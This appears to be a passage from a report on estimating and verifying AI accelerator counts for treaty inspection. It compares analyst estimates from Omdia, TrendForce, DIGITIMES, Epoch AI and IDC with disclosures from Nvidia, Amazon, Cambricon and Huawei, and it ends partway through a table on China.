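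The newspaper listed Omdia's inputs as companies' published capital spending, server shipments and supply-chain intelligence. It did not explain how Omdia combined them or handled conflicts between them. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) reported that Nvidia declined to comment.

Omdia's spending figures provide a rough check on its chip counts. It estimated that Microsoft spent $31 billion on servers that year and Amazon $26 billion. At $30,000 per Hopper, which is within Epoch AI's price range for the H100 in 2023, Microsoft's chips would have cost $14.6 billion, or 47% of its server spending, and Amazon's $5.9 billion, or 23%. Omdia put Nvidia's share of all server spending at 43%, so neither result is implausible. But this only tests whether Omdia's figures are consistent with each other, because spending was one of the inputs to its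 chip counts.

The table is also incomplete. Its seven Hopper figures add up to 1.73 million. If every quarter had matched Epoch AI's third-quarter figure of 791,000 H100s and H200s, sales for the year would have been 3.2 million. On that rough comparison, the table does not name the owners of nearly half the chips. The Chinese companies' totals include the weaker H20, so ByteDance's 230,000 chips probably provided much less capacity than Meta's 224,000. The article also says that ByteDance and Tencent "ordered" their chips and that the American companies "bought" theirs, which may or may not reflect a difference in Omdia's data.

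Nvidia's accounts don't show who uses its chips or where. They give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers without naming them, and a direct customer may be a server builder that sells to several users, as Libnanews' *Nvidia* points out. The equipment also isn't necessarily in the same place as the purchaser's head office.

Omdia's later free publications on the same market have been less useful for this purpose. An August 2025 release valued the GPUs and AI accelerators shipped in 2024 at $123 billion and forecast $207 billion for 2025, but these figures are in dollars. The February 2026 slide deck groups servers by rack power, and neither publication has a table of buyers.

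DIGITIMES's October 2026 report ranks buyers by number of servers and includes every type of high-end accelerator. According to UDN, Google and Amazon are the two largest buyers for 2026, Oracle and SpaceX AI have overtaken Microsoft, and the AI developer Anthropic enters in eighth place with 135,000 servers. Microsoft's fall from first place in Omdia's table is partly due to a difference in scope, because Omdia counted only Nvidia chips and Google mostly uses its own. DIGITIMES also expects the large North American cloud companies' share of these servers to fall from 78% to 68%. As smaller buyers' share grows, estimates that start from the published budgets of a few large companies will cover less of the market.

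### From capital spending to chips

The large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, publish their capital spending every quarter. An analyst can turn it into chips with two assumptions:

Chips bought = capital spending × share paid to the chip maker ÷ chip maker's revenue per chip

Nvidia's share of cloud operators' spending can change quickly. In *Chart*, an analysis for DIGITIMES, Chen (2026) calculated that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June 2026 quarter, while Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers was $48.7 billion. That revenue equaled 26.8% of the spending, down from 33.2% three quarters earlier. An analyst still using the old share would have estimated the revenue at $60.3 billion, which is 24% too high. At $40,000 a chip, the error would have added about 290,000 chips to the quarter's estimate.

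Some buyers don't disclose detailed spending plans. ByteDance has not done so for 2026, so TrendForce estimated both ByteDance's budget and the portion going to AI chips, which it put at more than half, according to I-Connect007's *Top Eight CSPs' CapEx to Surpass $710B in 2026*. Any count of ByteDance's chips based on this spending would depend on both estimates and on an assumed price per chip.

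TrendForce's forecasts suggest that spending and server numbers can be only loosely connected. In January 2026, it expected capital spending by the five big North American cloud companies to grow 40% that year. By August, it expected growth of about 90% for nine companies, including four Chinese ones. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) puts the nine companies' forecast total at more than $886.7 billion and the original five's share at nearly 90%, so the change of group explains little of the increase. Over the same months, TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in AI server shipments by only about three percentage points. More expensive components, larger machines, new buildings and payments for later deliveries could all account for the difference, but TrendForce's public figures do not show how much each contributed.

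Open estimates of ownership rely on the same evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers supplied about half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and capital spending, so its split isn't an independent check on Omdia's table. For xAI, it instead estimates the capacity of the company's data centres, which is physical evidence that an inspector could check.

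### The forecasts for 2026

TrendForce raised its forecast for 2026 AI server shipments twice in ten months. *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (October 2025) predicted growth of more than 20%, to 17% of all servers. *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (January 2026) raised the growth rate to more than 28% and put GPUs in 69.7% of AI servers and custom chips (ASICs) in 27.8%. The latest revision, *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (3 August 2026), raised the growth rate to nearly 31%. A later forecast, in UDN's *2027科技產業大預測／全球AI server出貨量年增36% 增幅優於2026年*, predicts 36% growth in 2027 and gives no new number for 2026.

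| Forecast | What it counts | Growth in 2026 | Units in 2026 | With GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October 2025 | AI servers | over 20% | not given | not given |
| TrendForce, January 2026 | AI servers | over 28% | not given | 69.7% |
| Omdia, from Galabov, February 2026 | "AI-optimized" servers | about 93% | about 3.59 million | not given |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | AI servers | nearly 31% | not given | not given |
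| DIGITIMES, from UDN, October 2026 | High-end AI servers | 56% | 2.37 million | nearly 60% |

The Omdia figures are sums of the labels on Galabov's chart, which add up to 1.86 million servers for 2025. Omdia's forecast has risen since June 2024, when it expected about 4.5 million AI servers in 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI becomes leading server workload as shipments of other servers drop*. The chart's labels for 2027 already add up to 4.7 million.

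TrendForce's free releases rarely contain a number of servers, so readers can't check the growth rates against anything. A total can still be pieced together from older figures. In early 2024, TrendForce expected 13.654 million servers of all kinds that year, 12.1% of them for AI, as I-Connect007's *Global Server Shipments Expected to Increase by 2.05% in 2024* reported. That makes 1.65 million AI servers. TrendForce later estimated growth of about 24% for 2025 and 31% for 2026:

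1.65 million × 1.24 × 1.31 = 2.7 million AI servers in 2026

The starting point is uncertain, however, and growth rates alone would not show this. In December 2024, TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis* (2024) put the total number of servers for that year at 13.7 million. Three months later, TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis* (2025) put it at 14.6 million. Applying the 12.1% share to the higher total raises the result for 2026 to 2.9 million. The share was also a forecast, made before the year's growth was known. I-Connect007's *AI Server Market Will Keep Growing Through 2025* later gave TrendForce's figure for growth in AI servers in 2024 as 46%.

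On a 2025 base of about two million servers, revising growth from 20% to 31% adds 225,000 servers. At four to eight chips per server, that is 0.9 million to 1.8 million more chips.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

DIGITIMES and TrendForce appear to disagree about both the mix of chips and the rate of growth. DIGITIMES defines high-end servers as those whose chips use HBM. TrendForce's category of AI servers seems to include cheaper ones as well, since its *DRAMeXchange Market Intelligence Service* covers AI servers with graphics memory, which mid-range chips use instead of HBM.

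That difference could explain the whole gap in the GPU share. In April 2026, TrendForce expected mid-range and low-end products to make up more than 32% of Nvidia's shipments that year, according to UDN's *TrendForce：供應鏈尚須調校 增添Rubin延遲風險*. Suppose the same proportion applies to all GPU servers. Of every 100 AI servers in TrendForce's count, 69.7 have GPUs, and 22.3 of those would be cheaper models. Without them, the GPU share becomes:

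(69.7 − 22.3) ÷ (100 − 22.3) = 61%

DIGITIMES's figure is nearly 60%. The match supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because TrendForce's 32% probably refers to chips and the calculation applies it to servers. DIGITIMES's total for AI servers is just over 2.5 million, which leaves only about 130,000 outside the high-end category. If the explanation is right, DIGITIMES must leave out many machines that TrendForce counts as AI servers.

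The same adjustment makes the growth rates harder to reconcile. If high-end servers are 78% of TrendForce's total and grew by 56%, the cheaper ones must have shrunk by about 16% for the total to grow by only 31%. But TrendForce expected new products to increase the share of cheaper models in Nvidia's shipments.

Part of the growth gap may instead come from the move to NVL72 trays. DIGITIMES has these trays rising from 24% of high-end servers in 2025 to 42% in 2026, and Nvidia's overall share passing one half for the first time. If Nvidia had exactly half in both years and its other servers held eight GPUs each, its servers would grow by 56% but its chips by only 19%. TrendForce expected Nvidia's high-end chips to grow by nearly 26%. But the result is very sensitive to Nvidia's assumed share. If that share rose from 48% to 55%, its chips would grow by 47%. And if TrendForce also counts trays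 as servers, the move to trays would raise TrendForce's growth rate too, and the gap would remain.

Even DIGITIMES's publications are hard to reconcile with each other. If 2.37 million high-end servers are just over 15% of all servers, the world total for 2026 is a little under 15.8 million. Yet DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：供料限制箝制出貨力道 3Q26全球伺服器將季增2.8％* (2026) forecast more than five million servers for the third quarter. Its growth rates imply about 4.9 million in the second quarter and 4.7 million in the first, so an annual total of 15.8 million would leave only about 1.2 million for the fourth. The two reports probably define a server differently, or one of them counts some machines as several.

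Differences in scope can also make accurate estimates look contradictory to an inspector. IDC (2025) put Nvidia's share of shipments of servers with GPUs at more than 90% in the last quarter of 2024, while TrendForce put its share of the AI chip market at about 70% in 2025. IDC's figure leaves out custom chips, so both could be accurate.

TrendForce's subscribers can settle some of these points. The contents page of TrendForce's July 2026 bulletin lists a table of quarterly shipments of AI servers and of all servers, from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. The AI server package, which includes the bulletin and a quarterly datasheet, costs $40,000 a year for five users, a small sum for a treaty body. The table would supply the missing totals, but its users would still have to ask TrendForce whether an NVL72 counts as one server or 18.

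## Company accounts and disclosures as a source and as a test

Analysts can also estimate chip sales from the accounts of the companies that sell them. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter, so anyone can divide that revenue by an assumed price to estimate how many chips it sold, without paying for a report or having contacts at a factory. Companies occasionally announce how many chips they have sold or installed, and these announcements give outsiders their best chance to check how accurate an estimate was.

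### From revenue to chips

The analyst divides a company's accelerator revenue among its models, then divides each model's part by its average selling price, which is the revenue from a chip divided by the number sold:

Chips sold = accelerator revenue × model's share of that revenue ÷ model's average selling price

Nvidia publishes its revenue. Epoch AI infers each chip's share of that revenue mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and takes chip prices from news reports and other analysts.

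For example, Nvidia's data-centre business had revenue of $115.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended on 26 January 2025. Of this, $102.3 billion came from "compute" and the rest from networking equipment. Compute includes a little software and rented cloud capacity, so Epoch AI treats 95% to 99% of it as hardware. At 97%, hardware revenue is $99.2 billion.

Epoch AI attributes about 13% of that period's revenue to the H20, the reduced-performance chip for China. Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the final quarter, soon after launch, or 11% of the year's hardware revenue. That leaves 76% for the H100 and H200, which the table below combines as Hopper. The table uses Epoch AI's price ranges. The middle price is the geometric mean of each range (the square root of the product of the lowest and highest prices).

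| Model | Revenue | Price range | Chips at lowest price | Chips at middle price | Chips at highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $75.4 billion | $25,000–$32,000 | 3.02 million | 2.67 million | 2.36 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $10,000–$15,000 | 1.29 million | 1.06 million | 0.86 million |
| Blackwell | $10.9 billion | $33,000–$42,000 | 0.33 million | 0.29 million | 0.26 million |
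| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.64 million | 4.02 million | 3.48 million |

This simplified version comes close to Epoch AI's quarterly calculation. Its table lists 2.67 million Hoppers, 960,000 H20s and 200,000 B200s for calendar 2024, a total of 3.84 million. Part of the difference is probably that Nvidia's fiscal year includes January 2025, when Blackwell sales were climbing.

The revenue is the same in every column, but the total varies by 1.16 million chips. Prices in the press varied even more. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts generally put the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, while SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times in September that Nvidia was charging $20,000 to $23,000. Nvidia's Hopper revenue implies sales of 1.9 million chips at $40,000 each, or 3.8 million at $20,000.

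Some of the disagreement is about what the price includes. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that an H100 server cost about $34,000 per GPU, and the GPUs alone about $24,000 each. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of them, and Nvidia receives none of what buyers pay for those companies' parts and labour. The analyst therefore needs the amount Nvidia received for each chip. Dividing the $75.4 billion by the server price gives 2.2 million Hoppers, and dividing by the GPU price gives 3.1 million.

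A mistake in dividing revenue among models can also move the estimated number of chips and their estimated capacity in opposite directions. If the analyst moves one percentage point of the revenue, about $1 billion, from Hopper to the H20, the count loses 35,000 Hoppers and gains 81,000 H20s, so the total rises by 46,000. But Epoch AI rates an H20 at only 0.15 of an H100, so total capacity falls by about 23,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty body that checked only the number of chips would miss this fall in capacity.

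Nvidia is the easiest company to study in this way. AMD, by contrast, reports one revenue figure for its whole data-centre business, which includes server processors as well as its Instinct AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct brought in 25% to 40% of the $3.24 billion that AMD reported for the second quarter of 2025, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The MI325X, an Instinct chip sold that quarter, cost between $10,000 and $20,000. If all the Instinct chips sold had been MI325Xs, the estimate would range from 40,000 to 130,000 chips.

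### The price of Google's TPU v7

Estimating Google's TPU supply takes a longer calculation because Google doesn't disclose how many it receives. Epoch AI starts from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives have said that custom accelerators account for roughly 65% to 70% of such revenue, which implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer for these chips, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Meta published this figure only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Epoch AI puts Google's 2025 spending at about $12 billion.

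Google doesn't publish the price either. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price that remains after production costs:

Price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

The seventh-generation TPU, or v7, costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. At a cost of $5,000 and a margin of 60%, its price would be $12,500. Epoch AI's simulation, which varies both cost and margin, gives a median price of $12,000 and a range of $9,800 to $14,700.

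The news site The Information also reported $12,000, and one analyst estimated $13,000. But a semiconductor research firm that Epoch AI doesn't name put the price at $8,000. The firm's figures for three earlier TPUs ($3,000, $6,000 and $4,000) are close to Epoch AI's ($2,700, $6,000 and $4,100), so the two seem to disagree about this chip in particular.

If the chip costs $5,000 to make, a price of $8,000 leaves Broadcom a margin of 37.5%. The bank UBS estimated 55% for Broadcom's custom chips, and on an earnings call Tan rejected a suggestion that the margin was between 45% and 50%. If the margin is 60% at the same price, the chip must cost $3,200 to make, which is 30% less than the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The higher prices look more likely, although Tan has an interest in persuading investors that Broadcom's margins are healthy.

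For every $10 billion that Google spends on the v7, it would receive:

- 1.25 million chips at $8,000 each
- 833,000 chips at $12,000 each
- 769,000 chips at $13,000 each

An inspector who used $8,000 when the true price was $13,000 would look for 480,000 chips that nobody had made.

Omdia's figures for 2024 show a similar gap. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 2.19 million TPUs that year, while Omdia credited Google with about 1.5 million of its own chips. If Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion on 1.5 million chips, it paid nearly $5,000 for each. That seems high, because Epoch AI estimates that two thirds of that year's TPUs were v5es, at about $2,700 each. But Epoch AI counts chips when Broadcom has them made, and Omdia may have counted them only after Google installed them.

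### Estimates against disclosed numbers

The table compares estimates with numbers that the companies disclosed. Forecasts have their own column.

| Chips | Company's figure | Estimate after the fact | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025, outside China | 4 million | Epoch AI: 4.3 million | none | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025, outside China | 3 million packages | Epoch AI: 2.54 million | none | 15% too low |
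| Amazon Trainium2, to February 2026 | over 1.4 million | Epoch AI's first estimate: 2.5 million | none | about 79% too high |
| Amazon Trainium2, 2025 only | none; about 1.1 million by calculation | none | Morgan Stanley: 1.1 million | close match |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia, 2024 | none | Omdia: 1.3 million | none | no test possible |
| Cambricon, 2025 | 117,436 sold, all products | IDC: 116,000 | none | 1% too low, but perhaps not independent |
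| Meta's own chips | "hundreds of thousands" by March 2026 | Omdia: about 1.5 million in 2024 | none | conflict, unless the scopes differ |

### Nvidia's round numbers

Epoch AI's total for both Nvidia generations, 6.84 million chips, is 2% below the disclosed seven million because the errors for Hopper and Blackwell largely cancel out. They would not cancel out if the total were measured in H100-equivalents, since a Blackwell chip is much faster than a Hopper chip.

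The Hopper result is also less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI already knew Huang's count when it made its estimate. Huang said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from four million Hoppers, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from the accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which would mean about five million chips at that price. Press reports had put the H100 at $20,000 to $25,000 by late 2024, but Epoch AI used higher prices for 2024 and 2025, partly to take account of Huang's count. The 8% error therefore can't show how accurate the method would have been without that count.

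Rounding limits the test further. If Huang rounded to the nearest million, the true number of Hoppers could be from 3.5 million to 4.5 million. For Blackwell, he gave six million and counted the two dies in each package separately, so the same rounding would allow 2.75 million to 3.25 million packages. Epoch AI's figure of 2.54 million is outside that range. Epoch AI also points out that the head of a listed company would be more likely to round sales down than up.

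Epoch AI offers several explanations for the Blackwell shortfall. It may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper. The 300,000 extra Hoppers in its estimate, at about $28,000 each, account for $8.4 billion. At the average price implied by its Blackwell figures, about $39,000, that would buy about 210,000 Blackwells, less than half of the 460,000 missing. Its Blackwell prices may also be too high, because it used the prices of chips in the GB200 and GB300 systems, and cheaper versions exist. If price were the only mistake, the true average would be about $33,000, the lowest price in Epoch AI's range for the GB200.

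Epoch AI does not describe adjusting its Blackwell prices to match Huang's figure, so the 15% error for Blackwell is probably the better guide to the revenue method's accuracy. The error may be larger for companies that disclose less than Nvidia, which reports its AI revenue every quarter and discusses its products with investors in detail.

### Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon does not sell Trainium chips to other companies in the way Nvidia sells GPUs, so Epoch AI had no comparable sales revenue to start from. It used evidence about Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, it estimated that two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then scaled this up to Amazon's whole stock:

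All Trainium2 chips = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of Anthropic's chips ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips

Epoch AI now puts the sites' share of Anthropic's chips at 70% to 85% and Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips at 60% to 90%, which gives a total of 1.9 million Trainium2 chips, with a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. In early January 2026, it estimated 2.5 million from the same evidence. In its data table of 28 January, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded two million, but eight days later Amazon announced a figure of 1.4 million.

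If the site estimate and Amazon's total are both right, the two sites hold 74% of all Trainium2 chips. Both shares would then have to be near the top of their ranges, because the highest values, 85% and 90%, multiply to only 76.5%. Either Anthropic uses nearly all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips or the sites hold fewer chips than Epoch AI estimated. Amazon has confirmed the chip type only for the Indiana site. An inspector with satellite images would face the same difficulty, because even a good count at known sites has to be scaled up to include chips elsewhere.

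Morgan Stanley made a more accurate estimate a year earlier. In February 2025 it used packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Amazon's total of 1.4 million also includes chips from 2024, but a SemiAnalysis chart suggests that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024. Dividing the total in that ratio gives 280,000 chips for 2024 and 1.12 million for 2025. The match is partly luck, because chips are packaged some time before they are delivered. The bank's packaging forecasts have also changed so much since then that this one success is a poor reason to trust the others.

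Amazon's announcement can't confirm or refute Omdia's estimate of 1.3 million chips for 2024, because that estimate includes the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips. Uncertainty about the number of older chips affects estimates of computing capacity less than it affects chip counts. The older chips are only about 30% as fast as Trainium2, so Epoch AI estimates that even a million of them would make up around 20% of the computing capacity of Amazon's own chips.

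The disclosed number is also uncertain. Amazon's written release gave "1.4 million chips landed", while its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Neither statement dated the count. Epoch AI assumes it dates from early February, about five weeks after the period its own estimate covered ended, and suggests an error of perhaps 10%. Converge Digest's *Amazon Q4 highlights accelerating AWS infrastructure spending* changed "landed" to "deployed", although some of the landed chips may still have been waiting for power.

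### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon provides the most exact disclosure. Its annual report for 2025 states that the company produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436. The difference, 10,237, presumably went into stock, so a treaty body would need both numbers.

IDC's figure of 116,000 is 1% below Cambricon's sales, but this is evidence of IDC's accuracy only if IDC settled on the number before Cambricon's annual report appeared. Reuters reviewed an IDC report on the Chinese market in April 2026, more than three months after the year ended. If Cambricon's figures were already public when IDC settled on its number, IDC could have used them.

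Cambricon's total also includes small "edge" chips, which go into devices outside data centres. Epoch AI estimated that Cambricon sold 13,901 of these in 2024 for about 471 yuan each. At the same price, Cambricon's 2025 edge revenue of 3.39 million yuan implies about 7,200 chips. Subtracting these leaves 110,232 of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip. The edge price is a rough estimate, but the Siyuan 590 count would be only 6.5% higher even if none of the total were edge chips.

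IDC's 116,000 is therefore 5% above the number of AI chips and only 1% below the total with edge chips included. If IDC meant to count only data-centre accelerators, as its market report does, the closer match with the broader total would be a little suspicious. But a 5% error would be very good for an independent estimate, so the match doesn't prove that IDC copied the figure.

Cambricon's sales figures also allow a fairer test of the revenue method than Nvidia's, because a price is available from outside the company. In September 2025, press reports put the market price of a Siyuan 590 at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Cambricon earned 6.48 billion yuan from data-centre products that year, which at those prices implies 81,000 to 108,000 chips. Even the top of that range is below the 110,232 that Epoch AI derived from the report, and the middle of the price range gives a count 16% too low.

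The same prices would have produced a much less accurate estimate for 2024. Cambricon's revenue that year was 1.17 billion yuan, which implies 15,000 to 19,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 25,000. One customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of the revenue, and Epoch AI suggests that it received a steep discount. Large buyers often pay less than the market price, so analysts who rely on published prices will tend to underestimate the number of chips. For a treaty body, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because it makes a state's incomplete declaration look accurate.

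### Numbers disclosed in 2026

In its results for the first quarter, Amazon (2026) reported that more than 2.1 million AI chips had "landed" over the past 12 months and that more than half of them were Trainium. The number of Trainium chips could therefore be anything from about 1.05 million to nearly 2.1 million. Epoch AI's discarded estimate implied about two million Trainium2 chips in 2025. That rate would have been barely consistent with Amazon's statement, leaving almost no room for Nvidia chips. Amazon's earlier announcement exposed the mistake because it gave a total for a specific chip model.

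In October Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, as Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reported. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, has the same rate but uses the words "AI chip". A year has 31.5 million seconds, so:

31,536,000 ÷ 14 = 2.25 million accelerators a year

This is only 7% more than the April figure, yet Amazon planned to raise its capital spending by about 72% in 2026, from $128 billion to $220 billion. More expensive chips, new buildings or higher memory prices could explain the difference. The two figures may also measure different things, since a chip can land months before anyone installs it. Jassy did not say what period the rate covers or how it splits between Trainium and Nvidia chips.

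In March 2026 Meta announced that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of chips from MTIA, its custom AI chip programme. This raises doubts about one of the best-known estimates, Omdia's figure of about 1.5 million of Meta's own chips for 2024 alone. If both figures cover the same chips, Omdia's was at least 50% too high, and probably much more. Omdia may have counted chips outside the MTIA programme, or chips that Meta had ordered but not installed. The Financial Times published the estimate without a list of models, so readers can't tell whether either explanation is right. Epoch AI thinks most of the deployed MTIA chips are older models, each much slower than an H100, so the effect on estimates of Meta's total capacity would be smaller than the effect on chip counts.

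Nvidia's most prominent figure of the spring was Jensen Huang's forecast of at least $1 trillion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Epoch AI's price ranges for Blackwell chips in the GB200 and GB300 systems run from $33,000 to $49,000. If Rubin cost the same, $1 trillion would buy between 20 million and 30 million packages. Rubin's price is probably different, and the revenue may include networking equipment, so the actual number could fall outside this range.

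### What companies leave out

Companies choose when to disclose chip counts. Amazon's highlights for the first quarter of 2026 included a count of AI chips. The highlights in its second-quarter release, *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026), included no count, only an annual revenue rate of more than $25 billion for the chip business.

Amazon's reported chip revenue is not much use for counting accelerators. In February, Amazon reported more than $10 billion a year from Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose processor. In April, it reported more than $20 billion, but that total also included Nitro, another line of Amazon chips, so an analyst can't tell how much of the apparent doubling came from Trainium. Epoch AI treats Trainium revenue as income from renting the chips out, which continues for as long as customers use them. Dividing a year's rent by the price of a chip would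 not give the number that Amazon bought.

Companies are less likely to disclose disappointing numbers. In late 2024 Intel told investors to expect sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, worth about $3 billion. By mid-2025 it had written off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, and Epoch AI found no later figure for Gaudi revenue. An analyst who had recorded Intel's forecast as actual sales would have had no disclosed total to correct it with. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, publishes no figure comparable to Cambricon's.

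The estimates that have been tested are also an unusual group, since many come from Epoch AI, which publishes its figures. Checking Epoch's results partly tests the firms that charge for their estimates too, because Epoch uses some of their prices and product shares, but it would be hard to tell which input caused a particular error. A subscriber who kept old editions of the SemiAnalysis or Omdia models could compare them with later disclosures, but outsiders can check only the few figures that newspapers print. A good record on those few would be weak evidence that the rest are accurate.

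Huang's figures leave out China but don't divide the rest of the world by country, and Amazon's don't show where the chips went. But Cambricon's report shows that a chip maker can publish exact numbers for both production and sales. A treaty could require the same numbers from every manufacturer, broken down by model and destination, so that inspectors would not need to guess a price.

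## Conflicting counts of AI chips in China

Outside estimates of the 2025 total for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, range from 200,000 to 812,000. American officials cited the lowest figure in June 2025. Six months later, they relied on a forecast of "a few million" for 2026 when they decided what Nvidia could sell in China. Counts of Nvidia chips in China are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts.

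### Estimates of Huawei's output

Most of the estimates concern two chips, the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, which combines two 910B dies in one package. Epoch AI found that estimates for the 910B in 2024 broadly agreed. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr reported about 400,000, and SemiAnalysis and the research firm Bernstein each estimated 450,000. The Financial Times reported only 200,000, and Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference. Only SemiAnalysis gave an estimate for the 910C, about 50,000. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, puts total Ascend shipments in 2024 at 507,000.

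The estimates for 2025 differ much more. The forecast in the table by the Japanese bank Mizuho also covered the older 910A, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

| Source of estimate | 910B | 910C | All Ascend chips, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | not given | not given | 812,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
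| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Mizuho | not given | not given | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 or fewer |

Epoch AI settled on an estimate of about 800,000 chips, with 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. It gave SemiAnalysis's estimate more weight because that firm published far more detail than the others. Epoch AI's total is therefore not independent evidence for the higher figures.

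The mix of 910Bs and 910Cs matters as much as the total number of chips. Epoch AI's results imply that a 910B has about 0.35 times the computing capacity of an H100, and a 910C about 0.77 times. At those rates, SemiAnalysis's count equals 554,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's equals 391,000. The two estimates differ by 15% in number of chips but by 42% in computing capacity.

### Why the 2025 figures differ

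The Commerce Department's figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees export controls. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him telling a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Epoch AI suggests he may have meant only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

That restriction would exclude a lot of chips. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei in violation of export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. An earlier article, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculated what Huawei could build from them:

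800,000 910Bs × 1 die + 1,050,000 910Cs × 2 dies = 2.9 million dies

By SemiAnalysis's own estimates, the Ascend chips for 2024 and 2025 required only about 2.0 million dies, so TSMC's dies could in principle have supplied all of them, with 900,000 left over to cover failures.

But excluding TSMC's dies may not bring the count down to 200,000. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They reject the 200,000 figure because SMIC could exceed it using a small part of its capacity.

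Leaving out chips with foreign memory as well would lower the count much further. A 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. CXMT had shipped little HBM before then. A count of wholly Chinese chips could therefore have been below 200,000 in 2025, but Kessler, as quoted, didn't limit his figure to such chips.

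He may instead have assumed a lower yield at SMIC's factories. Mizuho put the yield of the 910C at around 30%. An analyst who assumed 50% would expect about two thirds more chips from the same wafers.

The estimates were also made at different times. Mizuho and Kessler made forecasts in May and June, SemiAnalysis published its figure in September, and IDC's figure appeared after the year had ended. Baptista and Pan reported in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that IDC later put Huawei's shipments for the first half of 2025 at more than 300,000. If that is right, Huawei shipped more chips in six months than Kessler thought it could make in a full year. The close match between IDC's and SemiAnalysis's figures also supports the higher estimates, although IDC's analysts could have read the SemiAnalysis article before they finished their count.

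Kessler spoke of production and IDC counts shipments, so some of the difference could be chips that Huawei made in 2024 and delivered in 2025. That can't explain all of it, because the gap is 612,000 chips, more than SemiAnalysis's total for 2024. Delays could also have had the opposite effect. Huawei struggled to get its chips to customers for much of 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

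Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 910Cs and SemiAnalysis's 653,000 probably both count packages, even though each 910C contains two dies and the second figure is roughly twice the first. Bloomberg gave a separate figure for dies when reporting plans for 2026, and Patel and colleagues use the word "packages" when they work out how many 910Cs the available memory could support. An inspector who halved the SemiAnalysis figure to reconcile the two sources would hide a real disagreement.

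Huawei's revenue offers a rough check. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts its revenue from AI processors in 2025 at $7.5 billion. Divided among the three main totals, that gives:

- $9,200 a chip for 812,000 chips
- $10,700 a chip for 700,000 chips
- $37,500 a chip for 200,000 chips

The last price is above Epoch AI's range for the H100 in 2025, and the H100 is a faster chip. Sales of 200,000 are therefore hard to believe unless the revenue includes a lot of other equipment. Using this check to choose between 700,000 and 812,000 would require an independent price for the 910C.

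### IDC's count for China

IDC's table covers every major supplier to the Chinese market. Khaleej Times gave these figures for 2025:

| Supplier | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
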